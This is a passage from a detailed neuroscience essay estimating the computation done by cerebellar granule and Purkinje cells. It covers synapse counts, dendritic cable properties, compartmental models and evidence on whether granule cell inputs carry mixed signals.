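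A more serious problem is that granule cells' share depends on firing rates. The range of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second rests mainly on evidence from the cortex, and mossy fibres can fire much faster. In the model of lossless sparse encoding by Billings and colleagues, even inactive mossy fibres fired ten times a second. If mossy fibres averaged that rate and synapses elsewhere received one spike a second, granule cells would receive 0.6% to 1.6% of the spikes arriving at synapses. If synapses elsewhere received only 0.1 spikes a second, the share would be 6% to 14%. Counting synapses without allowing for how often they receive spikes could therefore understate the activity at granule cell inputs by a factor of ten or more.

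In *AIFoom Debate*, an online discussion about how quickly artificial intelligence could improve itself, two commenters estimated the brain's computation using different units. One multiplied 100 billion neurons by 100 cycles a second and argued that each neuron would need more than one operation per cycle. The other multiplied 100 trillion synapses by 0.25 spikes a second to get 25 trillion synaptic events a second. Granule cells would account for most of the first total but less than 0.3% of the second, assuming all synapses are active at the same rate.

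Counting synapses instead of cells also changes estimates that scale up from one part of the brain. Carlsmith guesses that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 billion neurons. If it has 5 billion, that is about 6% of the brain's neurons, so scaling by neurons multiplies its computation by 17. If those neurons have 7,000 synapses each, the visual cortex has 11% to 19% of the brain's synapses, and the multiplier is 5 to 9. Carlsmith notes that the cortex has a larger share of the brain's synapses than of its neurons, but uses neuron counts for this rough calculation.

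### The synapses on Purkinje cells

The main reply to the synaptic argument is that it covers only the granule cells' inputs. An estimate that counts synapses also has to include those between parallel fibres and Purkinje cells, which are far more numerous.

Each human Purkinje cell has many more synapses than older sources suggest. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* uses 10,000 to 100,000, and AI Impacts gives a maximum of 200,000. In *Non-allometric expansion and enhanced compartmentalization of Purkinje cell dendrites*, Busch and Hansel traced Purkinje cells in human tissue and found that one cell's dendrites total 6 to 7 centimetres in length. They estimate that a human cell may receive 500,000 to 1 million inputs, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 in a mouse.

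The lower end of that range has better support. Busch and Hansel measured an average dendritic length of 63,645 micrometres in five human cells, with about 6.8 spines per micrometre, which gives about 430,000 spines per cell. Spines are the small knobs where parallel fibres usually make contact. Some human spines have a cluster of about five swellings, and each swelling might be a separate synapse, although the microscope's resolution was too low to tell. Counting every swelling raises the total to about 560,000, still far short of a million.

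Andersen and colleagues counted 30.5 million Purkinje cells. Each receives 500,000 to 1 million inputs, so together they have 15 to 31 trillion synapses, nearly all from parallel fibres. The table compares these synapses with the inputs to 50 to 70 billion granule cells. It uses the AI Impacts total for the brain and Carlsmith's figures for firing rates and operations per spike.

| Synapses counted | Number | Share of the brain's synapses | Computation (FLOP/s) |
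|---|---|---|---|
| Mossy fibre inputs to granule cells | 0.20 to 0.28 trillion | 0.06% to 0.16% | 2 × 10¹⁰ to 2.8 × 10¹³ |
| Inputs to Purkinje cells | 15 to 31 trillion | 5% to 17% | 1.5 × 10¹² to 3.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| All synapses in the brain | 180 to 320 trillion | 100% | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 3.2 × 10¹⁶ |

Including the Purkinje cells raises the cerebellum's share from about a thousandth to between a twentieth and a sixth. If each Purkinje cell has closer to 500,000 inputs, the range is 5% to 8%. Kawato and colleagues' older estimate of 10 trillion parallel fibre synapses would make it 3% to 6%. All of these are far below the cerebellum's 80% share of neurons, but they are too large to dismiss and roughly in line with its 10% share of the brain's mass.

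The new measurements also cast doubt on the AI Impacts total. Its lower figure leaves only 40 trillion synapses for everything outside the neocortex, and Purkinje cells alone would account for between 38% and 76% of those. Either the brain has more synapses than the lower figure, or one of the other figures is wrong.

*The scale of the brain vs machine learning* includes Purkinje cells and gives the cerebellum 0.5 to 1 trillion of the brain's 10 to 30 trillion synaptic weights. But it cites no source for its count of 15 million Purkinje cells, and it uses the older synapse numbers. Replacing its cerebellar figure with 15 to 31 trillion would raise the cerebellum's share to about 40% to 60% of the total. That share is probably much too high, because the post deliberately assumes a low figure of 1,000 synapses for each neuron outside the cerebellum. The cerebellum's share therefore depends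 as much on the synapse count for the cortex as on the counts for the cerebellum itself.

### Which cell a synapse belongs to

Every synapse connects two cells, so counting it for both would count it twice. The usual rule assigns it to the cell that receives the signal. Under this rule, a granule cell has four synapses, and its contacts with Purkinje cells are counted for the Purkinje cells. If synapses were assigned to the sending cell instead, each granule cell would have between about 220 and 610 on Purkinje cells alone. Marr's figure of at least 300 Purkinje cells per granule cell falls within this range. The total for the brain would be the same under either rule.

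The receiving rule, which counts each synapse toward the cell that receives it, is better for measuring what one cell does. A granule cell sends the same spike to all of its targets, and sending it to 400 synapses takes no more computation than sending it to one. The Purkinje cell does the weighting and adding. Parallel fibre synapses are therefore a good reason to count the cerebellum for more, but they do not make a granule cell more complicated.

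The rule hides the fact that the Purkinje cell's synapses depend on the granule cells for much of their value. Suppose a Purkinje cell in a cat took its 200,000 inputs directly from the 7,000 mossy fibres that Marr estimated can influence it. Each fibre would supply about 29 synapses, all carrying the same spikes. If the cell just adds its inputs, 29 weights on one signal do no more than a single weight equal to their sum. The cell could therefore learn only 7,000 independent weights, even with 200,000 synapses.

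## Whether the dendrites compute separately

The 13 fast variables that a granule cell's known mechanisms might require include only one voltage for the whole cell, and the simple unit adds up all four inputs in one place. Neither assumption would be safe for a large neuron, because separate branches of its dendritic tree can each process their own inputs before the cell body combines the results. This is one reason researchers need artificial networks with several layers to imitate a neuron of the cerebral cortex. If a granule cell's four dendrites worked this way, counting the cell as one simple unit would underestimate its computation.

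### How branches can act as separate units

Voltage fades along a dendrite because current leaks out through the membrane. In a large neuron, a distant synapse can therefore change the voltage of its own branch a lot but that of the cell body very little. Many branches also contain channels that open when the voltage rises and let in more current, which raises the voltage further. If enough synapses on one branch are active together, these channels can produce a local spike that barely reaches the other branches.

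Suppose inputs A and B reach one branch and C and D reach another, and either branch fires the cell when both of its inputs are active. The cell then responds to A with B and to C with D, but not to A with C or B with D. No single weighted sum can do this. The weights of A and B must add up to at least the threshold, and so must those of C and D, so the four weights must total at least twice the threshold. But the weights of A and C must add up to less than the threshold, and so must those of B and D, so the same four weights must total less than twice the threshold.

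A granule cell could not do this even if its dendrites were perfectly separate, because each dendrite normally receives only one mossy fibre and so has no other excitatory input to combine with it. If inputs are either on or off, a local spike would only increase the effect of an active input, as a larger weight would. If inputs are graded, each dendrite could make the relationship between its input rate and its effect on the cell nonlinear, much as short-term depression already does at the synapse.

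The main exception is inhibition. Golgi cells contact the same dendrite tips as the mossy fibres, so inhibition could cancel the input to one dendrite without affecting the other three. This would work only if the voltage at one tip could differ considerably from the voltage in the rest of the cell.

### How far voltage spreads in a granule cell

Cable theory describes how voltage fades along a thin, leaky tube. The distance over which a steady voltage falls to 37% in a very long dendrite is

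λ = √(d Rₘ / 4Rᵢ),

where d is the diameter, Rₘ is the resistance of a square centimetre of membrane (higher values mean less leak) and Rᵢ is the resistivity of the fluid inside. The electrotonic length is the dendrite's real length, l, divided by this distance:

L = l / λ.

Delvendahl, Straub and Hallermann (2015), in *Dendritic patch-clamp recordings from cerebellar granule cells demonstrate electrotonic compactness*, provide all the values for mice. The average dendrite was 20.7 micrometres long, and their best estimate of its diameter was 0.52 micrometres, or 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ centimetres. They took Rᵢ from earlier work as 100 ohm-centimetres and estimated Rₘ at 1,420 ohm-square centimetres. This gives

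λ = √(5.2 × 10⁻⁵ × 1,420 / 400) = 0.0136 centimetres, or 136 micrometres,

and L = 20.7 / 136 = 0.15.

A steady voltage at the cell body fades to 1/cosh L of its value by the closed tip of a dendrite, which is a loss of only 1%. The loss is larger in the other direction, because current entering at a thin tip also has to supply the leak of the whole cell. The ratio of the two voltages is then

V(cell body) / V(tip) = 1 / (cosh L + B sinh L),

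where B is the conductance of the rest of the cell divided by that of an endless dendrite of the same thickness. In these mice the two conductances come to 1.80 and 1.56 nanosiemens, so B is 1.15 and the ratio is 0.84. If an input raises the voltage at one tip by a steady 10 millivolts, the cell body rises by 8.4 and the tips of the other three dendrites by 8.3.

The 16% difference arises because the current has to pass through a thin dendrite, which raises the voltage at the tip. Nearly all of the current still reaches the cell body, so little of the signal is lost. A steady current entering at a tip changes the cell body's voltage 99% as much as the same current injected directly into the cell body. A point neuron can therefore add up the inputs almost correctly.

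Real inputs are brief, but a rough calculation for them gives a similar answer. Nieus, Mapelli and D'Angelo (2014), in *Regulation of output spike patterns by phasic inhibition in cerebellar granule cells*, used a figure of about 26 picoamperes for the peak current from one mossy fibre in rats. The fluid inside a mouse dendrite has a total resistance of about 97 megaohms. By Ohm's law, this current would make the voltage at the tip about 2.5 millivolts higher than at the cell body. Once the current stopped, the difference would disappear within a few hundredths of a millisecond, whereas the whole cell takes more than a millisecond to lose its charge.

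### Recording from the dendrites

Delvendahl and colleagues worked with slices of cerebellum from mice averaging about five weeks old. They pushed fine glass pipettes towards likely glomeruli, trying to attach one to a granule cell's dendrite. More than 700 attempts produced 12 successful recordings. To rule out mossy fibre endings, they injected current, which makes a granule cell fire repeatedly but a mossy fibre ending fire only once. A fluorescent dye in the pipette then filled the cell and showed where the pipette was attached. The recording sites were 11 to 42 micrometres from the cell body.

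The main measurement was input resistance, the change in voltage per unit of injected current. It averaged 0.49 gigaohms in 14 cell bodies and 0.58 in 11 dendrites, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). When a current brought the cells closer to their firing threshold, the averages were 1.18 and 1.27 gigaohms.

With so few cells, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two sites are the same. Comparing the measured values with what a separate dendrite would produce is much more informative. Given the values above, a dendrite cut off from the rest of the cell would have an input resistance of about 4.2 gigaohms, seven times what the researchers measured. A sample of 11 is large enough to rule out a difference that large.

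They also compared the small voltage changes that spontaneous transmitter release produced at the cell body and in the dendrites. The average size was the same at both sites (p = 0.98), as was the time taken to rise from 20% to 80% of the peak, 1.04 milliseconds. The voltage changes then faded with a time constant of 1.9 milliseconds at the cell body and 1.8 milliseconds in the dendrites.

This second comparison is less sensitive than it looks, because only about a quarter of the events recorded at one dendrite should start there, and the rest arrive from the other three. If the local events were 19% larger, as the steady calculation implies, the average at the dendrite would rise by only about 4%. The spread of event sizes is a better guide, because strongly isolated dendrites would produce a mixture of large local events and small distant ones. The spread was slightly smaller in the dendrites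 than at the cell body (coefficients of variation of 50% and 61%).

Given the uncertainty in the dendritic resistance, L could be between 0.09 and 0.19, and a steady signal could lose between just under 5% and about 25% of its size from tip to cell body. A separate calculation, based on how quickly the membrane charged, gave an L of 0.12. The model behind the main estimate assumed that the axon leaks as much per unit area of membrane as the rest of the cell. *FHF-independent conduction of action potentials along the leak-resistant cerebellar granule cell axon* estimates that the far part of the axon leaks less than 1% as much. Removing nearly all of the axon's leak would raise L only from 0.15 to about 0.17.

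Earlier studies of young rats, with electrodes only at the cell body, estimated even lower values of L, 0.04 and 0.05. The last column of the table shows the steady-state loss from the tip of a dendrite to the cell body, calculated with the formula above (leaving out the axon for the rats).

| Animals | Membrane resistance (ohm-square centimetres) | Electrotonic length | Voltage lost between tip and cell body |
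|---|---|---|---|
| Young rats, 1992 estimate | 16,000 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Mice, at about −95 millivolts | 1,420 | 0.15 | 16% |
| Mice, at about −62 millivolts | 3,700 | 0.10 | 8% |

Differences in membrane leakiness explain most of the gap. The extreme values of Rₘ differ by a factor of 11, which alone would change L by a factor of 3.4, because L depends on the square root of Rₘ. Delvendahl and colleagues point out that their mice were older than the rats and their slices warmer. They cite an earlier study in which Rₘ fell from 9,200 in 8-day-old mice to 2,600 in 39-day-old mice. The mouse values are therefore probably the better guide to an adult cell, and the row for −62 millivolts is the most relevant to firing.

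### Models with one compartment and with many

Models of granule cells have ranged from one compartment to 52. Gabbiani, Midtgaard and Knöpfel described the first of three influential models in *Synaptic integration in a model of cerebellar granule cells* (1994). They used 13 compartments to represent the cell body and four dendrites of a turtle granule cell. They put six kinds of active channel in the cell body, placed the mossy fibre synapses at the far ends of the dendrites, and set the synaptic strengths so that two simultaneous inputs were just enough to fire the cell.

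The model's firing closely resembled recordings from turtle cells. In the model, the longest gap between two inputs that could still make the cell fire depended on when it had last fired, because of slow NMDA currents and a slow channel in the cell body. A single mossy fibre could make the cell fire if it was active more than 12 times a second. Above that, the output rate rose almost in proportion to the input rate, with a slope of about one half, up to 400 spikes a second.

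The most useful result for judging whether the dendrites compute separately is that the cell fired at nearly the same rate when its synapses were replaced with their average current, injected directly into the cell. The exact timing of the inputs and their position at the ends of the dendrites made little difference to that rate.

*Theta-frequency bursting and resonance in cerebellar granule cells* (2001) models the granule cell as a single compartment. The model includes the slow potassium current and persistent sodium current that the Pavia group linked to bursting and resonance, and it reproduces both behaviors. In some models of cortical neurons, bursting depends on current flowing back and forth between the cell body and a large dendritic tree. The group ruled this out for granule cells because they are so compact. The model supports that conclusion because it produces bursting without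 separate dendrites.

*Axonal Na+ channels ensure fast spike activation and back-propagation* (Diwakar, Magistretti and colleagues, 2009) uses a much more detailed model of the granule cell. *Modeling Spike-Train Processing in the Cerebellum Granular Layer and Changes in Plasticity* (Medini, Nair and colleagues, 2012) describes that model as having 52 active compartments, covering the dendrites, cell body, axon and hillock (the base of the axon). Each dendrite has one excitatory synapse and at most one inhibitory synapse near its tip. ModelDB's *Multicompartmental cerebellar granule cell model (Diwakar et al. 2009)* lists eight kinds of current, including several for potassium and one for calcium.

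Diwakar and colleagues needed the extra compartments mainly to model the axon. They had found that sodium channels, which produce ordinary spikes, are concentrated in the axon, especially the hillock, and almost absent from the cell body and dendrites. In the model, voltage changes spread from the dendrites to the axon with little loss. The spike then appeared almost simultaneously along the whole rising part of the axon and travelled back into the dendrites, with a delay of less than 0.2 milliseconds and a loss of less than 20 millivolts. The extra compartments therefore changed the account of where a spike starts and how it travels back into the dendrites, but not of how the cell adds up its inputs.

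A spike that travels back into the dendrites could help synapses learn, because it signals to each one that the cell has fired. But all four dendrites receive this signal within a fraction of a millisecond, so it acts as a single shared output, like y in the learning rule Δw ∝ y(x − w). Each synapse can adjust its weight w to its own input x without the dendrites acting as separate units.

The same group later treated one compartment as sufficient for studying inhibition. Nieus and colleagues wrote that the dendrites' electrotonic length was about 0.04 and that voltage and current losses were below 5% even with synaptic channels open, so the results "would not be different using single or multi-compartment models". They inferred this from earlier calculations and models and did not compare two versions of their own model. The low voltage loss depends on values from young rats. In adult mice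 it could be larger, although the current loss would still be small.

A one-compartment model that included transmitter drifting between synapses and two types of inhibitory receptor reproduced how inhibition affected the number and timing of spikes in recordings from five rat cells. One type of receptor influenced firing only when inhibition arrived within about 10 milliseconds of excitation, and the other when it arrived within about 50. This complicated behaviour comes from the time courses of the synapses and requires no separate processing in the dendrites.

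Medini and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison by building networks from both simple and detailed cells. The simple version had one Golgi cell and 1,680 granule cells, which used the same two-variable equations that Marín and colleagues fitted to recordings. It reproduced the timing effects of inhibition, and inhibition reduced the number of spikes from 720 to 576. The researchers concluded that simple cells can represent timing in large networks, but that detailed cells are needed to simulate plasticity and the electrical field outside the cells. The two kinds of cell differed in their channels as well as their number of compartments, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the dendrites.

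A model neuron needs several compartments to calculate the extracellular field, but this is little evidence that its dendrites compute separately. Parasuram, Nair and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Modeling of Single Neuron Extracellular Electric Potentials*, also found that models without enough detail did not reproduce the field reliably. An electrode outside a neuron detects current that enters the cell at one place and leaves at another. In a point neuron, current enters and leaves at the same place and cancels out, so there is no field to record. The extra compartments help researchers interpret electrode recordings, but other neurons receive only the cell's spikes.

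### A granular layer made of point neurons

In *A computational model of the cerebellar granular layer calibrated to experimental data* (2025), Tirado, Ortigosa and colleagues tested how much of the recorded activity of granule cells a network of very simple cells could reproduce. They modelled a cube of tissue 100 micrometres across, with about 300 mossy fibres, 3,700 granule cells and eight Golgi cells. Each granule cell was a leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron with fixed synaptic weights. They compared the model's activity with recordings from a 2024 experiment on live animals, taken before and after a drug blocked the granule cells' inhibition.

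In the model, 14.5% of granule cells responded to a simulated sound with inhibition and 45.3% without it. For a simulated puff of air, the figures were 17.7% and 31.8%. These percentages are weak evidence because they depend on how many mossy fibres the researchers chose to activate and on the weights they calibrated.

The responses to combined stimuli are more informative. About 5% of the cells responded to the sound and puff together but to neither alone, and 17.4% responded less to the combination than expected. Without inhibition, the figures were 10% and 0.2%. Both kinds of response had appeared in the animals. A point neuron can produce the first when two weak inputs together cross its threshold, and the second when the extra input recruits more inhibition. Similar responses in a live animal are therefore not evidence that the dendrites compute separately.

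The model matched the experiment only partly. Most of its cells responded to the combination much as expected, unlike those in the experiment, although Tirado and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a different way of classifying responses. The model also omits steady inhibition, unipolar brush cells and the electrical connections between Golgi cells. These omissions do not concern granule cell dendrites, but a model that leaves out so much cannot show that point neurons can account for everything the layer does.

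### What one compartment leaves out

Inhibition can still affect each dendrite slightly differently. Nieus and colleagues estimated that their stimulation activated an average of three Golgi cell connections per granule cell, so the four dendrites need not all receive the same inhibition. Suppose a steady excitatory current enters one dendrite of the mouse cell and an inhibitory conductance of 1 nanosiemens opens, which is between the maximum conductances they fitted for the two types of receptor (0.5 and 1.3 nanosiemens). If the inhibition only holds the membrane near its resting voltage, it reduces the current's effect on the cell body by 37% when it acts on the same dendrite and by 30% when it acts on another. If the dendrite were electrically isolated, strong inhibition would reduce the effect by close to 100% when it acted on the same dendrite and close to zero when it acted on another.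 Inhibition in the real cell is only slightly more effective on the same dendrite, and a model could approximate this with small adjustments to the weights.

Calcium is a stronger reason to treat the dendrites separately. Voltage spreads almost immediately, but a calcium ion would take nearly a second to diffuse 20 micrometres, and a cell normally binds or removes calcium sooner than that. Calcium that enters through the NMDA receptors of one dendrite could therefore stay there and change only that dendrite's synapse. A model that tracked this would need four local calcium levels as well as one for the cell body. However, the local levels would mainly affect learning, and a simple unit already allows each of its weights to change separately.

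The position of the axon also gives some inputs more weight than others, but it does not add a new way of combining them. Delvendahl and colleagues found that the axon arose from a dendrite in 5 of their 12 cells. If it left the dendrite halfway along, a steady current from that dendrite's own mossy fibre would raise the voltage at the base of the axon by about 10% more than the same current from another dendrite.

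Local spikes would be a more serious challenge, but no published recording appears to show one in the dendrite of a cerebellar granule cell. There also appears to be no report of a process confined to one dendrite making the response to several inputs larger than the sum of the responses to each. Ordinary dendritic spikes are unlikely because the dendrites have almost no sodium channels. NMDA receptors can amplify inputs that arrive together, but in such a compact cell the extra voltage would spread to all four dendrites and the axon. A single voltage for the whole cell could then represent the amplification.

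The absence of reports is only moderately reassuring, because few people have been able to make the necessary recordings. The 12 dendritic recordings used injected current and small spontaneous events, neither of which reproduces a strong burst from a mossy fibre at one dendrite. They also came from one part of the mouse cerebellum, and nobody appears to have made comparable recordings from human granule cells. However, a human dendrite with the same membrane properties and thickness would have to be about 136 micrometres long to reach an electrotonic length of 1, which is more than six times the usual length of a granule cell dendrite.

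A decisive experiment would stimulate one claw of a granule cell with a burst of glutamate as strong as a natural one, and use a voltage-sensitive dye to measure the response at that claw, at a silent claw and at the cell body. Two-photon lasers can release glutamate from an inactive compound at a chosen spot, so researchers would not need to attach a pipette to a dendrite. If the cell is compact, the silent claw should show most of the voltage change seen at the active one, and the response should grow smoothly with the amount of glutamate. A sudden jump confined to the active claw would be a local spike. Researchers could then release an inhibitory transmitter at either claw to see whether it cancels only that dendrite's input or weakens the input to both. They could also repeat the experiment in human tissue removed during surgery.

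## Whether a cell's four inputs carry different signals

A granule cell can detect a combination of signals only if its mossy fibres carry different signals and no single fibre can fire it. If one active fibre is enough to fire the cell, the cell is a relay. If all four fibres carry the same signal, the cell has no combination to detect, but it can still filter out noise. Suppose each fibre is active in 80% of the moments when something touches the skin and, by chance, in 5% of the moments when nothing does. A cell that needs at least three active inputs then responds to 82% of the touches and 0.05% of the moments without touch.

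Marr and Albus assumed that each cell samples a varied set of fibres more or less at random, and most later models are based on the same assumption. Physiologists have since recorded from granule cells in living animals to find out what signals the inputs carry, and their results conflict.

### How many inputs it takes to fire a cell

Chadderton, Margrie and Häusser (2004), in *Integration of quanta in cerebellar granule cells during sensory processing*, recorded from granule cells in anaesthetised rats. The cells seldom fired spontaneously, partly because of steady inhibition. A touch produced a rapid series of synaptic currents. A few close together made the cell fire a burst of spikes, but isolated inputs rarely did. A granule cell therefore usually needs several input events to fire, but these could all come from one mossy fibre firing in quick succession.

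Measurements from other animals give a rough idea of when one mossy fibre is enough to make a granule cell fire. *Properties of somatosensory synaptic integration in cerebellar granule cells in vivo* (Jörntell and Ekerot, 2006) reports that in cats, the largest response to a single fibre averaged 8.7 millivolts and faded by half in 5.5 milliseconds. *Multimodal sensory integration in single cerebellar granule cells in vivo* (Ishikawa, Shimuta and Häusser, 2015) reports a resting voltage of about −55 millivolts and a firing threshold of about −40 in four rat cells. Two fibres firing together would cover that gap of about 15 millivolts, which is too large for one fibre firing once.

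However, a single fibre could produce the required rise in voltage by firing a burst. In *Multiple signals evoked by unisensory stimulation converge onto cerebellar granule and Purkinje cells*, Shimuta, Sugihara and Ishikawa (2020) observed bursts in which inputs arrived about 3 milliseconds apart. At that spacing, 69% of one response remains when the next arrives, so three spikes would raise the voltage by 8.7 × (1 + 0.69 + 0.47), or about 19 millivolts.

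But the 16 mouse cells in that study had an average resting voltage of −73 millivolts, which is 33 millivolts below the firing threshold. On the same assumptions, the voltage rise from one fibre would level off at 28 millivolts however long the burst lasted, so the cell would need input from a second fibre to fire. The calculation mixes data from different species. It also ignores short-term depression, which would lower the totals, and any further build-up from slow currents, which would raise them. Still, it suggests that the same cell could act as a relay at one resting voltage and a combination detector at another. Golgi cells help to set that voltage. When Shimuta and colleagues injected current to raise the average to −57 millivolts, 11 of the 16 cells fired in response to a touch.

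### Recordings that found matching inputs

Jörntell and Ekerot recorded from decerebrate cats, whose cerebral cortex no longer communicates with the cerebellum and which need no anaesthetic during the recording. They chose a part of the cerebellum that handles touch on the forelimb and whose connections physiologists had already mapped in detail. In a summary of this work, *Synaptic Integration in Cerebellar Granule Cells*, Ekerot and Jörntell (2008) report that the inputs to any one cell responded to the same kind of stimulus on the same patch of skin. The cells also had a high firing threshold. They concluded that the inputs carry "virtually identical information" and that an important function of the cell is to remove noise.

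Bengtsson and Jörntell (2009), in *Sensory transmission in cerebellar granule cells relies on similarly coded mossy fiber inputs*, examined the pattern of activity as well as its source. Different mossy fibre pathways transform the same touch on the skin in different ways, and each pathway's pattern was still recognisable in granule cells' synaptic responses. Mixing several pathways in one cell should have blurred these patterns, so Bengtsson and Jörntell inferred that a granule cell tends to receive fibres that encode touch in the same way.

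These experiments are good evidence that some granule cells receive matching inputs, but weaker evidence that those cells receive no other kind, because a recording can reveal an input only if something activates it. A fibre that normally carries signals from the cerebral cortex would have carried little signal in a decerebrate cat.

### Evidence for different inputs

*Convergence of pontine and proprioceptive streams onto multimodal cerebellar granule cells* (Huang, Sugino and colleagues, 2013) traced connections in mice, which does not require activating the inputs. The study used viruses to colour two sets of mossy fibres. One set carries signals about the position of the forelimbs and upper body. The other comes from the pons and mostly relays signals from the cerebral cortex and other centres that control movement. Using a mouse strain with scattered fluorescent granule cells, the researchers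 could follow individual dendrites to the rosettes they contacted. Of 5,997 granule cells with a position input, 2,429 (40%) also had an input from the pons.

That percentage doesn't show whether the mixing is random. If each source supplied half of the available rosettes and every cell had four random inputs, 93% of cells with a position input would also have a pontine one. If each source supplied only a tenth, 28% would.

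The overlap between inputs differed by region. In part of the vermis, similar numbers of granule cells received position inputs and pontine inputs, but few received both. In the paramedian lobule, part of the hemisphere, nearly every cell with a position input also had a pontine input. Huang and colleagues also found that the forelimb area of the motor cortex sends axons to the pontine neurons that supply this lobule. A granule cell there could therefore combine a movement command with signals about where the limb is, although tracing cannot show whether the cell fires in response to the combination.

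Ishikawa and colleagues tested how granule cells in anaesthetised rats about three weeks old responded to puffs of air, noise and flashes of light. In crus I and II, two neighbouring parts of the cerebellar hemisphere, 60 of 133 cells responded to touch and 33 to sound. Eighteen (14%) responded to more than one sense. If touch and sound inputs reached cells independently, about 15 cells would receive both, so the result is close to what random wiring would produce. In the dorsal paraflocculus, where most cells responded to light, 6 of 30 (20%) responded to more than one sense.

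Some of these cells may have received both senses through a single mossy fibre. To check, the researchers compared the sizes of the first synaptic currents that each sense produced, since different synapses often produce currents of different sizes. In one cell, sound produced currents of 16.6 picoamperes and touch produced 8.6. The sizes differed significantly in 8 of 20 cells, so these cells must have received the two senses through separate fibres. The other 12 could have had either arrangement.

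There is less evidence on firing. When both stimuli were presented together, two of four cells fired more spikes than the total for the two stimuli presented separately, as a threshold would predict, but the other two fired fewer. The combined stimuli also produced only about 70% as many synaptic events as the separate responses added together. Ishikawa and colleagues attribute this to inhibition between the two pathways before they reach the granule cells. A less-than-additive response therefore doesn't necessarily reflect computation by the granule cell.

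Shimuta and colleagues asked whether a single granule cell can receive signals from the same touch by two routes. A puff of air on a mouse's upper lip produced responses in the granular layer after about 8 and 29 milliseconds. When the researchers used light to silence the touch area of the cerebral cortex, only the later response disappeared. The early signal therefore comes directly from the face, and the late one passes through the cortex.

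Half of the granule cells (12 of 24) received both the early signal, which comes directly from touch to the lip, and the late one, which is the cortex's response to that touch. Three cells received only the early signal, six only the late one and three neither. If the two signals were wired independently, about 11 cells would receive both, so this result also fits random mixing. The two signals are more alike than touch and sound, since both begin at the lip. But part of the voltage rise from the early signal remained when the late one arrived, and in the researchers' simulation this made the cell more likely to fire. A granule cell could therefore respond to the early signal followed by the late one.

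### Why the results conflict

The most important difference between the cat and rodent experiments is probably that the cats had lost their cortex. Mossy fibres from the pons are the most numerous kind, and many of the mixed responses in rodents seem to have depended on them. Ishikawa and colleagues note that the sensory responses they recorded took more than 10 milliseconds to begin, which suggests that the signals passed through the cortex. Decerebration would have removed such responses in the cats even if their granule cells were wired like those of the rodents.

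Anaesthesia could bias the rodent results in the other direction. Shimuta and colleagues used ketamine and xylazine, as did the rat study, and this combination makes cortical neurons fire in step. The cortex-dependent part of the granular layer's response was larger under these drugs than in awake mice, while other anaesthetics suppressed it. The awake recordings also showed a cortical contribution, but they measured the combined electrical field of many cells, so they cannot show how often the two signals reached the same cell.

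Whether a cell's inputs carry different signals also depends on its region, as the tracing in mice shows, and on the kind of activity that region receives. Witter and De Zeeuw (2015, *In Vivo Differences in Inputs and Spiking Between Neurons in Lobules VI/VII*) recorded from 23 granule cells in anaesthetised mice. Cells in lobule X, which handles balance, received about 27 input events a second at fairly regular intervals. Cells in lobules VI and VII, which have close links with the cerebral cortex, received about seven a second, mostly in irregular bursts. The interneurons that receive granule cell output showed a similar difference in regularity, so granule cells seem to pass on some of the pattern of their input.

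The cat and rodent experiments differed in species, preparation and region all at once, so it is hard to say how much species matters. The results conflict only on how common mixing is, since matching inputs in one part of a cat's cerebellum do not contradict mixed inputs elsewhere in a mouse's. The rodent experiments may underestimate the variety of inputs, because they classified them by sense or source. For example, Huang and colleagues would have counted two fibres from the pons as the same kind, even though such fibres can carry signals from quite different parts of the cortex.

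### How short dendrites limit the combinations

A granule cell can combine only the signals from mossy fibre endings within reach of its dendrites, even where the incoming signals are varied. Gilmer and Person (2017), in *Morphological Constraints on Cerebellar Granule Cell Combinatorial Diversity*, studied this limit in a model of the granular layer with realistic spacing. As they increased the variety of mossy fibre signals, the variety of combinations soon levelled off. Some cells received the same combination as others even when the inputs were extremely diverse, and this repetition increased when rosettes with the same signal clustered together.

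A simple calculation shows how large the effect of clustering could be. At the rosette density in the model by Billings and colleagues, about 15 rosettes lie within 17.6 micrometres of a granule cell, the average reach that *Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells* measured in a mouse. The calculation assumes that the roughly 44 granule cells corresponding to those 15 rosettes each receive input from four of them, picked at random.

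If each of the 15 rosettes carries a different signal, a cell's four inputs can form 1,365 different mixtures, and only about 3% of the cells have a neighbour with the same one. Any two cells have a 76% chance of sharing at least one rosette. If the 15 rosettes carry only five signals, with three rosettes for each, the number of possible mixtures falls to 65, and about 64% of the cells have a neighbour with the same one. Only 30% of the cells then receive four different signals, and the average cell receives 3.2.

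Houston, Diamanti and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the significance of morphological diversity for cerebellar granule cell excitability*, concluded from measurements of mossy fibres and granule cells that a granule cell could contact several rosettes of a single fibre, and so receive the same fibre more than once. Gilbert and Miall (2021), in *How and Why the Cerebellum Recodes Input Signals*, argue that if contacts are random, the four inputs very likely come from four different fibres. Which is more realistic depends on how close together a fibre's rosettes are.

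Gilmer and Person point out that repeated input combinations may be useful for timing. Timing the two-second tone in the earlier example took two granule cells with the same input but different time courses. If every cell had a unique combination of inputs, no two cells could respond to the same combination with different time courses. Groups of cells with matching inputs could provide several time courses for each combination, but they would represent fewer combinations. This would work only if the cells in a group respond differently over time in a behaving animal.

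### Wiring under the electron microscope

Electron microscopy can show which cells share an input without labelling or activating the fibres. Nguyen, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Structured cerebellar connectivity supports resilient pattern separation*, used it to map connections in the mouse cerebellar cortex, with software to trace the cells. They found that cells at both stages of the circuit shared inputs more than random wiring would produce. According to the summary by Jun, Park and colleagues in *Increased understanding of complex neuronal circuits in the cerebellar cortex*, pairs of granule cells tended to share mossy fibre inputs, and pairs of Purkinje cells received similar sets of parallel fibres. Some mossy fibres also connected to many more granule cells than others did.

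In theory, cells with different combinations of inputs can represent more patterns, but if noise makes one respond wrongly, no other cell carries the same signal to correct it. In simulations, Nguyen and colleagues found that the wiring they observed made the network more resistant to noise with a negligible loss of capacity.

The number of dimensions lost would depend on how much extra sharing there is. In the simplified calculation that gave 200,000 granule cells about 34,000 dimensions, 20% more sharing than chance would reduce the number to about 29,000, which is still four times the number of mossy fibres.

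*Structured sampling of molecularly classified mossy fiber inputs by cerebellar granule cells* reports that 53 granule cells in crus I, which contacted 166 mossy fibre endings, shared endings less often than random wiring within reach of their dendrites would predict. This is the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues found in the vermis. Real differences between the two regions could explain the disagreement.

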